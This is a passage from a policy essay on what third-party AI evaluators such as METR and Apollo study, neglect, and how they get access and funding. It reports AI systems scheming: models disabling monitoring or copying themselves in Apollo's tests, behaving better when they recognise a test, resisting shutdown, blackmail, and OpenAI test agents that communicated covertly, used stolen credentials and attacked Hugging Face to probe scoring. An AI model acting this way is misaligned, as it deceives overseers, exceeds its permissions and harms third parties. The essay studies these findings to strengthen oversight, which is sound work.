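Regulation pushes in the same direction. The EU's code of practice and California's law both refer to safety frameworks, and Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that will require annual outside audits of large developers' catastrophic risk assessments from 2028. But regulation can't be the whole explanation. Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and nine were about testing models for dangerous capabilities. These nine papers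 predate the code and the California law, although the companies may have expected some kind of regulation.

Some safety work also improves the product. Of the 80 papers, 39% were about better ways to use human feedback in training. Researchers first developed this technique for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful. None of the papers was mainly about safety when many agents interact. That count probably understates the research on this topic, because the search missed related work by Google DeepMind.

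The opinions of staff and founders are harder to measure. All three companies began partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, but Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis because it wasn't clear how they affect particular research decisions. One of the 80 papers does suggest that values matter. It was about deliberately building models with dangerous traits, such as deceptiveness, to study them. One of the companies published it even though Delaney and colleagues thought this kind of work offered companies little commercial benefit and might attract bad publicity, regulation and liability.

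Reputation, regulation and staff opinion probably all contribute, but the evidence doesn't allow a good estimate of how much each one matters. Their relative importance affects how long testing is likely to last. If developers test for biological risks mainly because their staff worry about them, testing could shrink as those people leave or as commercial pressure grows, whereas testing required by law should continue while the law is in force.

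A developer can spend heavily on studying a risk and still spend too little. A company might spend $200 million on biological testing to protect its reputation, while society would benefit from another $300 million of testing. By the definition used here, the risk would still be neglected, even though the company studied it more than any other risk.

### Telling neglect from a reasoned low priority

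A developer can have good reasons not to study a risk. In the worked example, the $20 million study is worth its cost to society only if it cuts the chance of an accident by at least about 0.2 percentage points ($20 million divided by $10.1 billion). If no known method could achieve this, the money would do more good elsewhere.

One way to check why a developer left out a risk is to ask for its reasons in writing, but most developers don't give any. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining which risks they left out of their frameworks. OpenAI and Meta stood out for publishing criteria for including a risk. It must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its effects must be sudden or irreversible. These criteria are sensible for deciding when to stop a release, but they are a poor guide to what to study. Dependence on chatbots develops slowly and may be reversible,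 so it would probably fail the last criterion. A risk that nobody has studied is also likely to fail the measurability criterion, and may therefore stay unstudied.

Cohere did explain why it left out one risk, that of models acting autonomously or copying themselves. It said that research on how likely this is lacks mature methods and clear accounts of how harm would occur. That could be a reasoned judgement, but the same could be said of any neglected subject, so an explanation like this needs a second opinion from somebody who would not have to pay for the research.

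A developer's past reports can be better evidence. Meta's average of 2.75 on environmental costs shows that detailed reporting is possible. A lack of methods is not a convincing excuse when companies stop reporting something they used to report and an interviewee says they stopped to avoid looking bad.

Outsiders could also offer to do the work for free. If a developer turned down a companion-chatbot study because of the cost, it should be willing to share usage records once a foundation offers to pay. If it still refused, cost wasn't the obstacle. The developer might be protecting the private conversations in the records rather than avoiding the results, but if privacy were its only concern, it should accept a secure way of analysing them.

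None of these checks can detect research that a developer has kept secret. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may withhold safety work for good reasons, such as to avoid teaching attackers how to defeat it. A foundation that looked only at published papers could pay for a study that a developer had already finished.

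## What third-party evaluators cover and what they leave out

METR and Apollo Research mainly study autonomy and deception. Developers have some reason of their own to study these subjects, since a model that lies to customers or damages the company's code is bad for business. The main contribution of METR and Apollo is to study dangers early, often before developers have a standard test for them. They do little on harms that are slow or ordinary.

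### How long a task a model can finish

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR gives people and models the same tasks, many of them in software, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that treats each doubling of task length as an equal step. One hour and 16 hours are four doublings apart, so success falls to 50% after two doublings, at four hours, which is the model's time horizon. On the same curve, the model succeeds 80% of the time only at tasks of about an hour and 40 minutes. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore can't be relied on to finish four hours of work.

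In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, its success rate never falls to 50% within the test, so METR has to extrapolate.

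Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but they require a lot of expert time. Horizons had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 128 hours within a year, or more than three working weeks. Timing three people on one task of that length would take 384 hours of expert work.

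METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, so the highest results depend partly on how accurate those estimates are.

METR also added tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff were judging work in their own field, which qualifies them well but makes their verdict hard for others to check. If they are right, evaluators can't yet make up for their staff shortage by having models write the tests. The results also suggest that time horizons are a better guide to work that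 software can mark automatically than to work that needs judgement.

### Tests for deception

Apollo's early tests put a model in a situation where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Apollo gave models a goal and then let them come across documents showing that their developer wanted something else. Apollo also gave them a way to act on this, such as switching off a monitoring program or copying themselves to another server. Five of the six models tried to scheme in at least one test.

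It's unclear how well a result like this predicts behaviour in ordinary use. *Lessons from a Chimp*, from the UK AI Security Institute, criticises research on scheming and compares it with attempts to teach apes language. Mayne summarises the critique in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, writing that good evaluations need control conditions and a careful definition of what they test, and shouldn't rely on anecdotes or exaggerate their findings. Controls matter a lot here because Apollo's prompts often told the model to pursue its goal above all else. A model that switches off its monitor after such an instruction may just be doing what it was told. When Apollo ran some of the tests without that instruction, some models still schemed, though less often.

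In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 settings, many unlike anything in the training.

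After training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though some serious failures remained. The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely.

That makes the thirtyfold drop hard to interpret. A hypothetical model might recognise 90% of tests and never misbehave in them, but act covertly in 4% of the cases it takes for real. Its measured rate would be 0.4%, the same as o3's after training, while its rate in real use could be 4%. The 90% and 4% figures are invented, and nobody knows how much of the real drop is due to the model recognising tests.

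Telling honest models apart from models that recognise tests is now one of the main problems in AI evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that Apollo, METR and CAISI all lack the time and access to investigate it rigorously. Apollo Research (2026) makes a similar point about loss of control and says the problem affects governments as well as third-party evaluators, so a security clearance wouldn't be enough.

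### When developers take up a topic

By 2026 developers were running their own tests for hidden bad behaviour and drawing strong conclusions from them. For example, Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would make it riskier. A post from Redwood Research argues that such assessments are less reliable than developers claim. METR seems to take a middle position, broadly agreeing with the companies that the assessments are reliable but with less certainty.

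METR's work has changed accordingly. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging people's work in ways that lead to catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, though not with every step of the argument. Anthropic had chosen the topic and made the argument, and METR checked it for flaws.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was broader. It found that AI agents had much worse judgement than human experts and that, on hard tasks, they often broke the constraints they had been given and acted deceptively. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on these findings. A company could discover the same problems itself, but a customer may trust the findings more if they come from someone who isn't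 selling the agents.

Sometimes a developer and an outsider study the same question at the same time. From August to October 2026, METR used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-defined tasks, progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research, but was very unsure of that figure.

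Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 using the company's own index of benchmark scores, because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's judgement about which evidence to discount may have been just as useful. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answer such polls quickly, and a company doesn't speed up twelvefold just because some of its employees do.

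Readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

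Assigning outside evaluators only the work that others neglect would handle these cases badly. A few years ago, that rule would have had them test for scheming. Now that large developers run their own tests for it, a funder following the rule might conclude that the gap has closed and stop funding outside tests, just as the companies begin to rely on their own results when they release models. The rule might never have assigned outsiders to measure the speed of AI research at Anthropic, because the company was already measuring it.

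Scheming may still be understudied, but a funder would need to know how much study is enough, and probably nobody can estimate that well. It seems more practical to expect the role of third-party evaluators to change. Once developers have adopted a type of test, these evaluators can spend less time inventing versions of it and more time checking how the companies use it.

Not every topic will move like this. Developers can add a scheming test to their pre-release checks, but not a six-month study of whether people become dependent on a chatbot, so outsiders who start studying this should probably expect to keep doing so.

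### An inquiry after an accident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. The incident involved the interaction of many agents and the use of models inside a company, two subjects that developers have weak reasons to study.

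The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly.

Wijk and colleagues were able to add an account of the agents' motives based on the agents' own reasoning. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to communicate. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If agents only wanted the answers, hiding them better might prevent such attacks, but agents that want to understand or fool the scoring could attack anything connected to it.

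The outsiders also got OpenAI to share more data. The original plan was for two days on site. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out how incomplete these records were, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set. They estimate that they ended up with records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

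The researchers' biggest difficulty was reading all the records. Many ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. These analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice. For example, one described another agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the other agent was being deceptive. Worse, the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The researchers saw no sign that the model lied to them but couldn't rule it out.

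The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would help. METR thinks a full investigation should cover root causes, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects one to take weeks or months. The outside evaluators also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't try to confirm its claims. So the public got two partly overlapping accounts of what the agents did, but had to rely mostly on OpenAI for an explanation of why they became willing to do it.

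### How far the usual case for outsiders applies

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, credits third-party evaluation with three strengths. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any developer employs or contracts. They come from many places, institutions and disciplines, so they notice things that developers miss. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, unlike contractors, whom the report calls second parties.

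Scale and diversity are good reasons to let a large number of researchers test released models, but weaker reasons to use METR and Apollo, which are small. Only a few people will ever get access to an unreleased model or a sensitive internal record, so the evaluations that need the most access are the hardest to staff with a large and diverse group.

Independence is also a matter of degree. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents, and they say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and I see no reason to doubt them, but readers can't tell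 which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

Other critics worry more that evaluators and developers are too similar. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, write in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that many evaluators share friends, professional circles and ways of thinking about risk with AI companies' staff. Kalkar and colleagues, who quote them, warn of an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, used to work at OpenAI, and a former head of an OpenAI team leads the auditing group AVERI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

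Some of this is unavoidable, because for years the main place to learn how frontier models work was inside the companies that make them. Handing the work to government wouldn't remove the problem, since governments recruit from the same companies, as CAISI did with Collin Burns.

Evaluators with similar backgrounds can still disagree. Redwood and METR disagree about how far to trust alignment assessments, and UK AISI disagrees with much of the research on scheming. These disagreements are about how to test for deception and how much the tests prove, and none of these groups seems to doubt that deception is among the most important things to test for. If a shared outlook does harm, I would expect it to be in the choice of what to test, where nobody in the group thinks to object.

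Kalkar and colleagues suggest managing bias, as forensic science does, instead of assuming that independent, well-qualified people don't have it. They also want teams with a wider range of skills. An accessibility study, for instance, would have disabled people try the product in the homes and workplaces where they would use it. METR and Apollo would struggle to staff such a study, and their ability to elicit a model's full capabilities would be of little use in it.

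Some critics of evaluators worry more about catastrophe than the evaluators do. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who works with ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction, argues that evaluation organisations aren't independent of AI companies. It also argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from developers, who should have to show that their models are safe, and let everybody act as if a model is safe until somebody finds a problem. This second objection applies equally to government institutes.

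### Everyday harms

The most serious complaint about coverage is that outside evaluators concentrate on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues found that this is true of most of the planning for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates, which focuses on catastrophic risks from frontier models. They fear that the resulting evaluators will be able to answer developers' questions but not those of the employers, schools and hospitals that use AI.

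They use hiring as an example. The same model might draft emails at one company and screen job applicants at another, and only the second use may need an independent check. Testing the model before release won't show whether the screening is fair, because that depends on the applicants, the instructions and what the recruiters do with the results. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) similarly argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that static benchmarks and short tests reveal little about how a system performs in the real world or whom it affects.

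The laws are more mixed than the complaint suggests. Of the eight American laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues compare, only three focus explicitly on catastrophic risk. Connecticut's pilot programme, one of the other five, covers AI systems and lets the state decide which harms count. But the only two listed as making assessment mandatory, the Illinois law and the federal FRONTIER AI Act, are among the three that focus on catastrophic risk. If the other schemes stay voluntary, most of the guaranteed demand for evaluators will be for work on catastrophic risk.

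Developers' preferences reinforce this focus. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model kills at least 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. The bill wouldn't cover a tool that unfairly rejected a million job applicants. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as extra evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. Outsiders invited to test a company's claims will naturally work on the subjects those claims cover.

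The papers that Reuel and colleagues collected include plenty of outside work on everyday harms, so the complaint that these harms are neglected is too broad if it covers all outsiders. But most of that work uses public information or released models. The gap is in work on these harms by outsiders who also have good access to companies' data.

Funding and publicity may make this worse. A foundation set up to prevent catastrophes will mostly pay for work on catastrophes, and striking results are easier to publicise. Mayne sees evaluations as a way to steer scarce researchers and grants towards the most severe threats. On that view, a test that overstates how likely a threat is takes researchers away from other threats. The ControlAI essay hints at demand for striking results. It says the group seldom uses evaluation organisations' work in its campaigns, but does use a report on models resisting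 shutdown and Anthropic's results on blackmail.

Some safety researchers defend "scary demos" because they bring new money and talent into the field. Mayne expects the immediate gain to outweigh the distortion, but he points out that the new money tends to stay with the threat that attracted it, so a frightening demonstration of scheming won't do much for research on social effects. Exaggeration may also damage the field's credibility later. I haven't seen good evidence of how strong this incentive is. METR has reported that models design useless evaluations and that employees overestimate their own speed-up, and an organisation that only wanted to alarm people would be unlikely to publish those findings.

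Evaluators can reasonably reply to this complaint that there are few of them and an engineered pandemic would be far worse than a bad hiring tool, so they should work on the pandemic. They are right about the size of the harm, but the choice should depend on how much good the next few researchers would do on each problem.

Suppose catastrophic risks cost society an expected $50 billion a year and 200 researchers already work on them, while an everyday harm costs $5 billion a year and no one works on it. If ten researchers could reduce the everyday harm by 1%, they would save $50 million a year. Ten more researchers working on catastrophic risks would have to reduce those risks by another 0.1% to save as much. They might easily do that, especially if they had a new idea. I made these figures up, and real ones would be very uncertain, but they show why it can make sense to assign the next ten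 researchers to a harm that is ten times smaller.

Switching to a new subject also takes a lot of work. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) estimated that running an evaluation was often only about a tenth of the total work, and that a good set of tests could take a small team several months to develop. Models and tools have changed a lot since then, but if developing the tests is still most of the work, moving METR's staff to testing hiring software would waste much of what they know.

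Studying everyday harms may not require moving specialists away from the work METR and Apollo do. A study of hiring tools, for example, needs employment lawyers, statisticians and people who understand recruitment, few of whom would otherwise be testing models for scheming. The shortage of specialists is a good reason for METR and Apollo to continue their current work, but funders would have a poor reason to ignore everyday harms if they relied on that shortage. The two kinds of work would compete mainly for money and for developers' willingness to share data.

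## How third-party evaluators get access and money

A foundation can pay a university to study whether people become dependent on a companion chatbot, but only the chatbot's developer can provide the usage records. Developers also control access to unreleased models, internal test results and the logs of AI agents working inside the company. A third-party evaluator can therefore choose which neglected risk to study, but it needs the developer's permission to study it properly.

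The need for permission affects what evaluators study, even when no developer refuses access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that expects a developer to dislike a study may never propose it, which leaves critics no refusal to point to. Government institutes such as CAISI also rely on voluntary agreements.

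Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test released products, download open models, or recruit volunteers who share their own chat histories. But a developer can close the account of a researcher who keeps asking its model for dangerous things. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create "safe harbors", rules that protect researchers who test in good faith and follow accepted practice.

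### From the public product to the model's internals

Testing the public product shows what ordinary users can get from it. This is the right test for some everyday harms, but it measures dangerous abilities poorly because the safeguards hide them. The results also come too late to influence the release.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access before release into three kinds. One is black-box access, in which evaluators send prompts and read the answers but can't look inside the model. The developer can make this much more useful than the public product by supplying a version without refusal training, switching off the filters around it and showing evaluators the model's written reasoning.

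Black-box tests are better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer on average once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Testers often share a single connection with a cap on use, according to Axios. If the cap were 500 attempts a day, 3,000 attempts would take six days, which is longer than some evaluators get.

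With grey-box access, evaluators can see the probability the model gives to each next word or part of a word. They can multiply these probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer, without running it until that answer appears. This works only for an answer they already have in mind, and the model could word the same advice in many other ways. Grey-box access also lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. This can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

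White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change the calculations inside a model, so they can look for internal signs that it is lying or deliberately doing badly on a test. This behavior is hard to detect with black-box testing, because a model that hides an ability may give the same answers as a model that lacks it. White-box methods have worked well on open models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model.

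Evaluators also need time. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One to three weeks may be enough to run existing tests but is rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Short deadlines are especially bad for work on neglected risks, which often have no ready-made tests.

Developers can give evaluators information as well as access to the model. At a minimum, they can answer a yes-or-no question about their own results. For example, OpenAI confirmed to METR that its internal findings didn't contradict METR's. METR could report that statement but couldn't check it without the underlying results. Full transcripts of a developer's tests would let an evaluator see whether the developer had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

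Charnock and colleagues group evaluators' access into three levels: AL1 (black-box access and minimal information), AL2 (grey-box access and substantial information) and AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They think leading developers could offer AL2 today. But they designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and even AL3 includes no records of how people use the model. An evaluator with AL3 access to a companion chatbot might therefore still not know whether its users had stopped seeing their friends.

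### Internal records, staff and levels of assurance

Internal documents let evaluators judge a company's reasoning as well as its model. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had a version of Anthropic's risk report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator with this material can say whether the company's conclusion depends on something the public can't see.

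Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Some weaknesses are in a developer's internal systems rather than its model. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities that testing the model alone wouldn't have revealed. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, call this the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

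Access levels describe what evaluators get to see. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, as of January 2026. At this end of the scale, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole company.
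- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still less on trust.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that would change their conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say the top two levels aren't feasible yet. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows why AAL-4 is so hard to reach. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to know that no important record was missing, and even the larger set of records that OpenAI eventually shared was incomplete.

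These audits would nominally cover some neglected risks, since one of Brundage and colleagues' four risk categories is social effects, such as addiction to AI. But the auditors would mainly check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If a company has promised nothing about dependence on its chatbot, and no law or accepted practice covers the subject, the auditor has very little to check until someone does the basic research.

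### The security risks of letting outsiders in

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops and the views of 39 experts, including people from developers and evaluation groups. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it. Google supported the project, so a developer has some connection to its advice on how developers should treat outsiders, though the paper includes a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily Google's.

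The study lists seven security threats:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities without stealing the model itself
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- compromised credentials, such as a stolen password
- access that persists after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues examine seven threats, which could lead to someone using the model as a weapon. They give each threat a rough severity rating for each of six types of access, from sending queries to working with the developer's computing infrastructure. They then propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access their work requires, ending it on a fixed date, and planning on the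 assumption that someone will break in.

Some of the threats have simple remedies. Charnock and colleagues' January paper suggests accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and on-site rooms where evaluators can read documents. Evaluators can also run some deeper tests through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers.

Knowledge is harder to control. An evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. If the same person later works with a rival developer, they will still have that knowledge even if their account has been closed. Confidentiality agreements help, as do waiting periods before an evaluator can take certain jobs.

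Security requirements can also determine who can be an evaluator. A large consultancy can afford secure offices and background checks more easily than a university psychology department. The department may not need them, because it can study companion chatbots without access to the model's internals. The main risk in such a study is that users' private conversations could leak. Hurel and colleagues want controls proportionate to the risk, which here would mean strict privacy rules and fairly light protection against model theft.

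The RUSI study leaves out access by government regulators, so it can't settle whether developers' secrets would be safer with a government institute than with a third party.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then said his company would give outsiders similar access. Charnock and colleagues describe Amodei's promise as one for an ongoing arrangement.

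Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the work includes red-teaming, assessing the models' alignment and testing their safeguards. The deal isn't exclusive on either side, and Anthropic said the details were "still being worked out".

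Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Spread evenly, their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, several times UK AISI's budget, though it's unclear how much would go to evaluations.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. They wrote that an embedded evaluator shouldn't be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

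Accenture appears to fail the second condition. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it was forming a joint business group with Accenture and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). A damaging report on either company's models could therefore hurt Accenture's consulting business. That business also gives Accenture experience of how ordinary companies use AI, which METR lacks. This experience would be valuable for studying everyday harms, but the announced work is mostly the kind of testing that specialists already do.

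The other dispute was about publication. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR responded on 14 October with its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced terms the next day, and a person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open in negotiations. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

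| Tier | Access | Publication | Known participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees now have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can redact material in narrowly defined categories. METR can object publicly to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the passage said.

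Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that other METR researchers who work with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR's other staff from checking the team's reasoning or learning much from it. Anthropic also withholds the design of its models because evaluators may work for its competitors too. It says it will try to share this information when the stakes justify it.

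SecureBio has much less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company.

METR's heavily redacted November report doesn't show how well the new publication rules work. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the METR project began earlier and was separate from the embedded-evaluator scheme. A critical report from the embedded team would be a better test of the rules.

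Even METR's access has a serious gap for work on neglected risks. The embedded team can't see customer data, so it couldn't do the companion-chatbot study or measure how a model treats job applicants in real use. There are strong privacy reasons for this restriction, but it means the most generous access Anthropic has announced is for studying the company and its models rather than their effects on users.

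### Who pays and who chooses the subject

Evaluations can be expensive even when access is free. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that meeting a request for a harder cybersecurity test would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before the scoring software was written.

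Developers have the most money and the most obvious interest in the result. When a developer pays, it can choose the evaluator, the subject and the amount of access, and it can hire a different evaluator next time. Kalkar and colleagues compare developers to banks before 2008, which could take a security to another rating agency if the first refused to give it the top rating. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

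A developer can give up some control over an evaluator's funding by putting the money into a trust. Meta initially gave $130 million over six years to an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about removed posts. Meta can't take that money back after a decision it dislikes, but the board still depends on Meta for later payments.

Philanthropic donors choose the broad subject of the evaluations they fund. METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, planned to use its own funds for its work inside Anthropic. Critics still question its independence, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors could easily fund a study of companion chatbots, though many donors to AI evaluation care most about catastrophes. They also can't buy the developer's usage records, so the developer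 keeps considerable influence over what their money can achieve.

Officials choose what government grants fund. UK AISI's alignment fund, for example, pays for work on a topic that the institute chose. Grants are well suited to neglected risks because a government can pay for work that has no commercial customer. But priorities change with the political leadership, as CAISI's did in 2025.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund. Developers would pay fees on a sliding scale, and an independently governed administrator would use the money to hire licensed evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that set out the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would first check their competence and security, then compare prices among the suitable bids. The developer could object to an evaluator that was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it couldn't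 pick a friendlier one. Evaluators would be paid for completing the work, whatever the result.

The main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Companies must pay a fee to support the board, but they still hire their own auditors. Kalkar and colleagues' fund would go much further by paying for the evaluations themselves. The fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 are a closer match, because they fund the government's review of drug trials.

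Under this proposal, lawmakers, not evaluators, would decide which risks need independent evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to take a broad view that includes everyday harms, and to phase in requirements as reliable methods become available. But the law may not cover a neglected risk, and there may be no reliable method for evaluating it. The fund would offer grants for new methods and training, which could pay for a way to measure dependence on chatbots. A full study of that dependence might still have to wait until lawmakers require it.

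The Health Effects Institute, another of Kalkar and colleagues' examples, may be a better guide for this kind of work. It studies the health effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee handles the research and another reviews it, and both are independent of the sponsors. Air pollution slowly harms outsiders, as do many of the AI risks that developers have weak reasons to study.

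A compulsory fund could copy this by reserving some of its money for subjects that researchers propose. If it collected $200 million a year and reserved 10%, the reserve could pay for one $20 million study a year, like the one in the earlier worked example. Requiring proof of harm before paying for research would leave neglected risks unstudied, though companies might object to funding research into harms that nobody has yet shown to exist.

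### Which risks the laws pay for

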